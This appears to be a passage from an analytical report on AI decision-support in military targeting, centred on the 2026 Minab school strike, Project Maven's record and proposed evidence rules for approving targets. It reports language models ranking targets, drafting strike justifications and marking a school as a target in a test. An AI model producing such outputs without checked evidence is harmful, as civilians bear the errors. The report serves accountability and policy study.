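The Kabul strike supports the objection to comparing machines with an ideal human observer, but it can't show that a classifier would have done better. A program that correctly detected "car", "man" and "container" would not have settled whether the man was a lawful target, and one trained to recognise suspicious routes might have made the same mistake as the human observers.

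### How a school remained a naval base in the records

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab was easy to recognise as a school long before the strike. Walls and entrances separated it from the naval base by 2016, and the old watchtowers had gone, according to Just Security. The school had a website and was active on social media (Military Times, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026), and it appeared in Iranian business listings (Albergotti, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Some pupils were children of Guard officers at the base, but that did not make them or their school lawful targets.

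Accounts differ on how much the American analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 understood. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based on interviews with officials, says the analyst recorded remarks about modifications to the site. An American official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A remark about new walls would have been a reason to look again, but an entry reading "school" should have been enough to stop an attack until somebody resolved the discrepancy.

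In both accounts, the information never reached the main target database, and the people developing targets did not know that the building was a school. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit agency pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so the Minab entry was probably one of many that nobody had updated.

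Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The Free Press Journal, citing the New York Times, reports that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. Imagery of that age would come from about 2019, yet commercial pictures from 2018 already show a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The military's imagery may have been older or less detailed than the commercial pictures. If it did show the pitch, the reviewers had evidence of the school and did not recognise it.

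On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to collect their children. Many children were still at school when the missiles hit. The Los Angeles Times reports two Tomahawks, while Just Security counts three missiles. Estimates of the death toll have changed as investigators identified bodies, sometimes by DNA. The most careful public count comes from Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties and found the name of every person in its minimum figure.

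| Source of the figure | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, quoted in March 2026 | At least 175 | No separate figure |
| Iranian state media, also in March | 168 | No separate figure |
| The Minab prosecutor, 9 April | 156, including a foetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, 8 October | At least 157 | 123 |

The first row comes from Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, and the next two come from Airwars' record. The Associated Press gives 168 as the top of Airwars' range.

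### The reviews before the strike

Former military officials told Albergotti that reviewers normally check each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike to confirm that it is legitimate. If they see an anomaly, common practice is to request a computer comparison of older and newer satellite images, so an error that nobody notices wouldn't prompt one. The officials didn't know whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab. They said that without a newer image to compare, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the label.

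It is also unclear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target, a decision that American procedure leaves to the commander. The command did review its targets before the war. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the agencies vetted this target.

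No member of the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site, according to the Los Angeles Times. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by roughly 90%, leaving one person out of ten at Central Command, and the military had also chosen not to involve them in planning. Their reviews had become routine but were not required. The teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, so they might have found the school's website, but the officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts.

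The no-strike list might also have protected the school. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date and that the cuts had stopped his office's work on updating it.

The pace of planning made all of this worse. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that Maven had reduced much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. But more time alone would not have saved the school, because the record had been wrong for roughly a decade and earlier reviews had not corrected it, even without the time pressure of a war.

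According to The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg's findings, confidence in the military label stayed high as the target passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of catching a mistake. If they catch mistakes independently, a wrong target gets past all five about 3% of the time. If all five read the same entry and none has a source that contradicts it, the wrong target gets past them nearly every time. A lawyer who receives a file describing a naval headquarters can correctly advise that a naval headquarters is a military objective, and her advice looks like a fifth approval of the building.

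### What is known about the software's part

People created the wrong label years before American forces used Maven against Iran. The United States has confirmed that it used AI to process intelligence and help analysts during the campaign. The rest of the public account depends on unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not released its report.

Those officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site entered Maven with its wrong classification, along with other potential targets, and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the software, but could not explain why those staff had expected it to flag outdated intelligence. If they are right, the software did harm partly because staff wrongly believed it was checking for outdated intelligence.

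Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame, because analysts had missed the changes in the images and the public information about the school. The director of a Ukrainian drone company, who had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that he saw a targeting failure rather than an AI malfunction.

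Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) questions whether "human error" can be neatly separated from software that filters and arranges what people see. The two positions are compatible, because analysts can be to blame for the wrong entry even if the software made later reviewers less likely to question it.

Just Security suggests that if Maven used the old label without a separate check, it may have "laundered" an existing error by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. On a screen that combines more than 150 data feeds, a building's priority ranking appears to rest on a great deal of evidence, even if the building's military status depends on one old database entry. Military Times reports that a language model in Maven, Anthropic's Claude, ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. A justification drafted from the wrong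 label would have repeated the error. No public account shows what the reviewers of this target saw, so Just Security's explanation is plausible but not established.

None of these accounts mentions a confidence score for the school. The high confidence investigators found was people's confidence in a record. Minab therefore can't show whether a classifier's score is reliable or whether an officer would have overruled a low one, but it does show that several people can approve a target without anyone identifying it.

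Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it can examine far more images and documents than people can. A later test gives some reason to doubt this. The research organisation Vals AI gave current models recent satellite images of the site, including one with children on the playground, and asked them to mark or rank military targets. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school building as a target in 69% of ordinary runs, though results varied considerably between developers. Being asked for targets may have encouraged the models to find some, and Albeu describes no comparison with human analysts. A program that only had to report what had changed since 2012 would have an easier task. But recent images and a capable model evidently do not prevent the mistake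 by themselves.

### Legal assessments of the strike

The two main legal assessments agree that the attack was unlawful but disagree about whether it was a crime. Just Security finds two possible violations. The building was a civilian object, so directing an attack at it violated the rule of distinction, unless the American allowance for a reasonable belief applies. Officers also violated the duty to verify if they did not do everything feasible to check the building's current use. Just Security finds that duty hard to reconcile with relying on years-old data about a fixed site, whose conversion was visible in public satellite images.

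Journalists identified the school from public sources, as Völkerrechtsblog points out, citing the lawyer Marko Milanovic. This is good evidence that identifying it before the attack was feasible. However, the journalists searched after the attack and had one widely discussed building to examine, while Central Command had more than 1,000 targets to check. That weakens the comparison for an individual analyst, but not for the military as a whole, which had years to check a fixed site and decided how many targets to attack on the first day.

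Just Security assesses criminal responsibility under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined. Under the statute, attacking a civilian object is a war crime only if it is intentional, and relying on an old database entry that everyone believed falls well short of intent. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person had a duty, such as updating the record, and culpably neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

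In September 2026, the United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg instead stressed the building's old label. Even if both accounts are true, intelligence about who was at the site would not have shown what the building was.

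The disagreement is partly about the legal standard and partly about who has to know of the risk. The officers who approved the target apparently had no doubts about it, so it would be hard to prove that any of them was reckless. The institution had more warning, because auditors had criticised its database, an analyst had recorded the changes, and civilian protection staff knew the no-strike list was out of date. Human Rights Watch says the strike cannot be reduced to "a blameless mistake" and wants investigators to establish what those responsible knew or should have known.

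The attackers may have had time to reassess the target before the next missile hit, since Just Security describes an interval in which the principal moved children to a prayer room and phoned their parents. But a teacher who survived recalled less than a minute between the first two hits, according to Airwars. If she is right, nobody could realistically have identified the school from the first explosion, and the decision to send more than one missile was made during planning.

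Völkerrechtsblog argues that when software shapes the information, the duty to verify covers the software as well as the target. Commanders would have to assess how reliable the system is, and having a person approve its output would not be enough. At Minab, asking whether Maven checked the age of its sources would have been more useful than testing how well it recognised objects, which would have missed the problem. If commanders had learned that Maven did not check, their staff would have had no reason to rely on the software for that.

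The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In the meantime, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell which reviews took place or what each reviewer saw.

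### Maven in Syria and Somalia

A strike in Syria shows how a correct detection can lead to a wrong identification. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Katrina Manson's book about the project, describes the night in October 2019 when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said the people in the vehicle were farm labourers going home from an olive press. The attack killed his two friends and blew off his right arm.

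The American military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Someone then decided that the vehicle was hostile, and there is no public explanation of how. Without Maven, the commander might never have known it was there. A detector that finds more objects near a battle gives people more to judge under the same pressure, so civilians can be worse off even if its detections are accurate.

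*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi's joint investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. The table's figures come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row follows from the first two.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
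|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths goes with the larger number of strikes. If strikes had remained as deadly on average as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes, and about 19 reflect deadlier ones. A few unusually deadly strikes could account for those 19.

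American policy changed at about the same time. Early in 2017, the Trump administration designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, so strikes there no longer had to meet the "near certainty" standard. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that forces could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabab, with less vetting by other agencies. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the share that harmed civilians. The new rules were already in force during the last months before Maven, so simply comparing the periods before and after Maven can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the software.

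The casualty figures are disputed. In early 2020 the American command for Africa acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). They were a woman and a child killed by a drone strike on 1 April 2018.

Before that strike, members of a task force watched live video of people getting into a pickup truck and carefully logged each "adult male", yet they mistook Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam for a man. A Pentagon inquiry, which The Intercept published in *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), found that some of the Americans were inexperienced but that they had followed standard procedures. The strike took place about four months after Maven reached Somalia, so it is not a clear example of unaided human error, although nothing in the public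 account connects the software to it.

Maven's first models detected objects poorly in unfamiliar terrain, with accuracy below 30% and at times below 10%, according to Manson's book. Developers had trained them on thousands of hours of Somali video, so the models may have worked better in Somalia. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept sees no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm, but concedes that too few cases are public to establish what part AI played. To find out whether reviewers caught the software's mistakes, investigators would need to know which strikes began with a Maven detection and how many detections the reviewers rejected, but the Pentagon rarely discloses even whether a strike used AI.

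## Procedures that stop an attack when identification is not established

American procedure already stops an attack on a target that nobody has identified, but staff can proceed if they find an identification in the file, however old. A stricter procedure would specify what evidence an identification needs, how recent that evidence must be and what happens when it is missing.

The table sets out such a procedure for targets that decision-support systems propose. Some steps come from American doctrine, and one comes partly from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would require someone to check each target against a second source. The steps marked "synthesis" combine the law of war with the research on scores and reviewers. No armed force appears to use the whole procedure.

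| Step | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every proposed target starts as "not identified" | Synthesis, from the presumption of civilian status |
| 2 | Kind, identity and present legal status are separate entries, each with named and dated evidence | Doctrine separates identification from legal validation; the dated entries are synthesis |
| 3 | A score may prompt a search for evidence but cannot fill the status entry | The IDF says no tool can be the sole basis for a target; the stricter rule is synthesis |
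| 4 | Old evidence expires | Doctrine limits the age of imagery for collateral damage estimates; a limit for evidence of status is synthesis |
| 5 | A second, independent source must support the status entry | The House bill proposes a second source; the test of independence is synthesis |
| 6 | The reviewer records a view before seeing the score | Synthesis |
| 7 | Missing or conflicting evidence blocks the next step | Doctrine for a missing identification; synthesis for conflicts |
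| 8 | Losing track of the target resets the process | Doctrine |
| 9 | Overrides are few, named and logged | Synthesis, modelled on a rule for weapon waivers |

### How the steps work

A target that starts as "proposed" can move forward because nobody objects, but one that starts as "not identified" can't move forward until somebody adds evidence. The Pentagon already treats AI-generated code in the second way. Guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 classes such code as unverified input and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

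Separate entries keep good evidence on one question from hiding a lack of evidence on another. A sharp photograph of an army truck, for example, provides evidence for the kind entry but none for the status entry. The status entry should also record whether the legal finding concerns this one target or what Wolf calls a class of target. If it concerns a class, the reviewer also needs evidence that this target belongs to that class.

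An officer can use a score to decide which file to open first, and can cite it under "kind" if testers have measured the system on similar images. For an enemy warship, the status entry only has to record that the ship is still in enemy hands and has not surrendered. The rule therefore adds little work even if, as supporters of tested scores may object, a warship's status follows from its kind.

How long evidence lasts should depend on how quickly things of that kind change. If a share *r* of similar sites changes use each year, the chance that a site still has the same use after *t* years is:

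*(1 − r)ᵗ*

Suppose that 5% of military buildings change use each year. The chance that a building is still in military use is then about 90% after two years and 70% after seven. A commander who accepts a drop of ten percentage points would set the age limit for evidence at two years. If 5% of trucks change hands or loads every hour, the limit would be two hours. Evidence older than the limit leaves the entry blank, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

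Two sources are independent only if a mistake in one would not have caused the same mistake in the other, so staff have to trace both to their origins.

A reviewer who records her view before seeing the score may still defer to it. Holbrook's volunteers answered before the robot did, and still usually changed their answers when it disagreed. The record is useful mainly because it shows when a reviewer has changed her mind. If she moves from "not identified" to "identified" after seeing the score, she should have to name new evidence other than the score. Nobody appears to have tested whether this requirement reduces deference to software.

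Conflicting evidence has to be explained rather than averaged. If a database lists a barracks and a business directory lists a school at the same address, someone has to find out which is out of date, or whether both are right about different parts of the site. If a crew loses sight of a truck in a tunnel, the identity entry no longer holds, and neither does anything that depended on it, including what the crew knew about the truck's load. A new picture can restore only the entry for kind.

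An override can waive the procedure's own requirements, such as the age limit or the second source, when waiting would be dangerous. The law still applies, so the commander must reasonably believe that the target is a military objective. The log records who waived which requirement, why and for how long.

The same steps should apply to targets that people propose. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argued after the Minab strike that the problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it used AI.

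### A compound with a score of 0.97

Suppose a program proposes a walled compound as a target, with a score of 0.97 for "military compound". The file contains a seven-year-old satellite photograph, an eight-year-old database entry, and a language model's summary describing the site as an active barracks.

The reviewer first sees the file without the score. She writes that the photograph shows a watchtower and a vehicle yard, and that she can't tell who uses the compound now. She then goes through the entries.

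| Entry | Evidence in the file | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Photograph of a wall, a watchtower and a vehicle yard, seven years old | Expired |
| Identity | The coordinates and outline match the site in the database | Filled |
| Present legal status | Database entry, eight years old, and a summary that repeats it | Blank |

The status entry has one source, which has expired. The language model took "active" from the database, so its summary is not a second source.

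The reviewer now sees the score, which the program calculated from the seven-year-old photograph. If 5% of such sites change use each year and the score is calibrated, the chance that the compound is military today is about 68%. A perfect classifier given the same photograph would raise this only to 70%, so she could learn far more from a new photograph than from a better score.

The target therefore stays "not identified", and planners can't assign a weapon to it. The score still justifies asking for a new image and searching public records. Suppose the new image shows no watchtower and a new gate onto the street, and a local directory lists a technical college at the address. The target is then blocked until someone resolves the conflict. If the college is real, staff correct the database and consider the site for the no-strike list.

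The search could also confirm the program's proposal. If the new image shows army lorries, and a radio intercept from yesterday places a battalion headquarters in the main building, the reviewer has two recent sources that would not both be wrong for the same reason. She fills in the status entry and gives it an expiry time. The usual collateral damage estimate would still follow, as would a second identification before the attack.

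If clouds cover the site for a week and no other source becomes available, the attack on the compound stays blocked. The compound may be a headquarters, in which case the attackers have lost a week. But if soldiers inside started firing mortars, observers' reports of the fire would be new evidence of the compound's status, and the commander might not need an override.

### Classifiers that can decline to answer

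Engineers can also build a stop into the classifier itself. With a reject option, the system passes a case to a person when its score is too low. If the scores are calibrated, the threshold follows from the cost of a mistake and the cost of a review. The system should answer only if its score *p* satisfies:

*p > 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong answer)*

If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as a review, the threshold is 98%, so the compound, with a score of 0.97, would go to a person for review. Someone has to choose that ratio, and the choice is as much moral as technical. The rule also fails when an unfamiliar object gets a high score.

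Conformal prediction is a method that makes a classifier output a set of possible labels instead of a single label. Engineers take *n* labelled images that they did not use for training. For each one, they subtract the score the classifier gave to the right label from 1, so a small result means that the right label scored well. They choose a tolerance for error, *ε*, and find a cut-off, *q*:

*q = the kth smallest result, where k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up*

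For a new image *x*, the set *C(x)* contains every label *y* that meets the cut-off:

*C(x) = {y : 1 − score(x, y) ≤ q}*

Suppose there are 99 labelled images and the tolerance is 5%, so *k* is 95. If the 95th smallest result is 0.70, the set for a new image includes every label with a score of at least 30%.

| New image | Army truck | Civilian truck | Missile launcher | Set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
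| Clear daylight | 94% | 5% | 1% | Army truck |
| Dusk | 58% | 38% | 4% | Army truck, civilian truck |
| Dust storm | 36% | 33% | 31% | All three |

The system reports a label for the first image and passes the other two to a person. The mathematical guarantee is that the set will contain the right label, *Y*, with a probability of at least 95%:

*P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − ε*

This holds even if the classifier's scores are badly calibrated, because a poor classifier produces larger sets. But it requires the new images to come from the same mix as the 99 labelled ones, and that condition is hard to meet in a war.

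The guarantee is also only an average. Suppose the system examines 900 images taken by day and 100 taken at dusk. The sets could omit the right label for 18 of the daytime images and 32 of the dusk images. That is 50 mistakes in 1,000, which meets the 5% tolerance, although almost a third of the sets at dusk are wrong. The guarantee does not apply separately to sets with only one label either. If 600 of the 1,000 sets are of this kind and they include all 50 mistakes, more than 8% of the single labels the system reports are wrong.

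Legal status is outside the guarantee altogether, since a set containing "army truck" would count as correct for the grain merchant's truck too.

In practice, a system that passes difficult cases to people also changes over time, because engineers retrain it on the answers people give. Those answers come mostly from unusual cases. Both the retraining and the skewed sample can invalidate the original cut-off. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to keep the guarantee. Its system, CARE, learns from each human answer where the AI tends to be wrong and corrects it on similar cases. It recalculates the cut-off by weighting past cases to account for how the system chose them for review. It also sends people some extra cases whose answers would teach it the most.

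The researchers tested CARE on driving collisions, hate speech, robots' use of tools and hazards in workplace videos. It needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods they compared it with. On the workplace videos, with a tolerance of 5%, it passed 21.7% of cases to a person, compared with 57.1% for a method that only calibrated the AI's confidence. In the driving test, its average error stayed below 5% in each of six kinds of situation, though the guarantee doesn't cover this.

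These results are good evidence that a machine can limit errors by passing cases to a person, but they depend on assumptions that would not hold in targeting. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person is always right, and their experiments used the data sets' own answer keys instead of human decisions. The error tolerance covers all cases, including those the person decides. If 21.7% of cases go to a person who makes no mistakes, up to 6.4% of the machine's own decisions can be wrong within a 5% total. If the person got one in ten of those cases wrong, the total could exceed 7%.

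CARE is also meant to let the machine decide more cases alone. In the procedure above, a confident single label would save a reviewer work on the entry for kind, but she would still have to fill in the entry for status.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

A weapon that selects its own targets needs a way to stop an attack after launch. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

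This stops a weapon that strays outside its limits, but a weapon can misidentify a target without leaving them. A drone that misidentifies and attacks a school inside its assigned area has kept to the geographic limit. The directive's requirements for testing and human judgement are meant to reduce that risk, but do not specify what evidence an identification needs.

The directive also covers weapon systems, but it is less clear how far it applies to a program that only shows proposals to an officer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This change would be sensible because a program that shows a false target on a thousand screens can do more harm than one faulty drone.

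The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had told senators that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing new threats and lessons from Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. The update was due on 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December.

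### Tests for protected emblems

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes that software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is visible. Testers could check this before anyone uses a system, and a system that recommended such a strike would fail. Commanders would also have to certify that the system had passed tests for local conditions and aid organisations. The ICRC would set up a working group on standards and training data.

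Aid workers have good reason to want such a test. They travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, use a lot of communications equipment and talk to armed groups to arrange safe passage. A program trained mainly on military activity could mistake this for signs of a target. According to the article, emblems appear to be absent from training data or treated as background, but the data are not public, so outsiders can't confirm this.

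A pass would mean little without enough trials. A system that misses one emblem in ten has about a 12% chance of getting through a 20-image test without a miss. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than one in 100, testers need it to recognize the emblem in 299 images without a miss. The images also have to resemble those from the war in question.

Enemy forces might exploit the rule by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks, but Just Security argues that an enemy's crime does not remove the duty to protect civilians. The stop could also be temporary, with the emblem blocking the software's recommendation until a person finds evidence of misuse and any required warning has gone unheeded.

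The emblem test should be used only to stop attacks, because a missing emblem does not make anyone a target. The conventions protect the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, but aid groups use many other logos, which a system would have to learn separately. Schools and homes usually have no emblem, so this test would not have protected the pupils in Minab.

### Proposals in Congress and at the United Nations

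On 16 September 2026, the congressional Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission heard from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three other witnesses (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Oliverio reported their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

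The House bill comes closest to requiring evidence. For five years, whenever American forces used an autonomous or AI-enabled system in an attack, a commander or operator would have to verify the target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The military would also have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Representative Don Beyer and three colleagues introduced the bill on 16 July, and it went to the U.S. House Armed Services Committee.

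The wording leaves a large gap. In the case of the compound, a person had typed the eight-year-old database entry, so it was not "exclusively generated" by AI. An officer could cite the entry as the second source even if the program had also used it. Requiring the source to be recent and independent of the system's own data would close most of the gap. The bill also doesn't define "artificial intelligence-enabled system", so it is unclear which planning tools it would cover.

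The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, concentrates on the weapon and its records. A system that could not stay within its limits would have to stop the engagement until its operator and commander had assessed what went wrong. This is stricter than Directive 3000.09, under which further input from an operator may be enough. A drone that lost contact would not be allowed to select new targets by itself. The system would also have to give operators information about the quality and sufficiency of its data, which could include a warning that a photograph was seven years old. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each selection. These provisions do not require a second source.

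Broader wording is more common. The Senate's draft defence bill would ban lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Senate committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds could claim to meet any of these standards, because none of them specifies what she has to check.

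The ICRC has proposed limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objects by nature, which would rule out using them against most buildings and all people. But the UN talks on autonomous weapons concern those that select and attack targets themselves, so a treaty might leave out programs that only propose targets.

### What stopping costs

A procedure that blocks doubtful targets will also block lawful ones. Suppose a program proposes 900 lawful targets and 100 civilian objects, and the procedure stops 180 of the lawful targets and 80 of the civilian objects. If new evidence later clears 120 of the 180, the force loses 60 lawful targets and spares 80 civilian objects. But one of the 60 could be a launcher that later fires at a city. Blocking a lawful target matters least when it is a building, which will usually still be there the next day, and most when it can move.

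Nobody has published real figures of this kind. The House bill would require a report on how far its procedures had "prevented or delayed" the use of force, but not a count of the mistakes they had caught. Congress might therefore see the drawbacks of stopping attacks without the benefits.

Commanders have good reason to worry about delay. According to Bloomberg News, the April 2026 targeting doctrine states that AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting and attacking a target, and that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon memo of 28 September takes a similar approach to approving counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. That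 makes sense for a device that may save a base from drones. Applied to strikes, the same rule would require an explanation from the officer who stops an attack, whereas the procedure above requires one from the officer who approves it.

Attackers also control much of the time pressure they face, since they decide when a planned campaign begins and how many sites to hit on the first day. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried old intelligence into the Minab operation at unprecedented speed and scale while reducing the opportunities to verify it. If software cuts an hour's work on a target to several minutes, a commander can use some of the time saved to check the target's status. For fleeting targets, planners can decide in advance what evidence would be enough, so that a crew that finds a launcher has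 only a short list to complete.

These procedures should not delay a soldier under fire, who needs no database or second source to shoot back. The House bill also exempts missile defence, where people may have only seconds to react. But troops might describe ordinary attacks as self-defence to avoid the procedures. That would be harder if the exemption covered only responses to attacks that are under way or imminent, and if soldiers had to record afterwards what they saw.

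Overrides can become routine in the same way. Requiring a more senior officer's approval for each further override and reviewing the reasons every week would be better than setting a fixed quota, which might run out just before a justified request. If officers keep waiving the age limit because they can't get new imagery, the force needs more imagery or a shorter target list.

A reporting rule for weapon waivers offers a partial model, since it covers decisions about weapons rather than individual targets. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, why, and how long it expects the waiver to last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, gives the deadline as 30 days after a waiver.

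Even without overrides, staff may fill in the entries without looking for evidence. An October 2026 review by Congress's audit agency suggests that written principles are easily neglected. The agency surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three of the 10 didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, which the Pentagon's guidelines encourage. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

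Commanders could plant test files among the proposals to find out whether reviewers are really checking them. Some files would describe sites that the testers know to be civilian, with old photographs and high confidence scores, and others would describe lawful targets with good recent evidence. Testers would have to withdraw every planted file before it reached the people who assign weapons. If reviewers stopped only 8 of 20 test files that described schools, the procedure would not be working, even if the forms looked complete. If they also blocked half of the test files on lawful targets, the commander would know that the procedure was stopping lawful attacks too.
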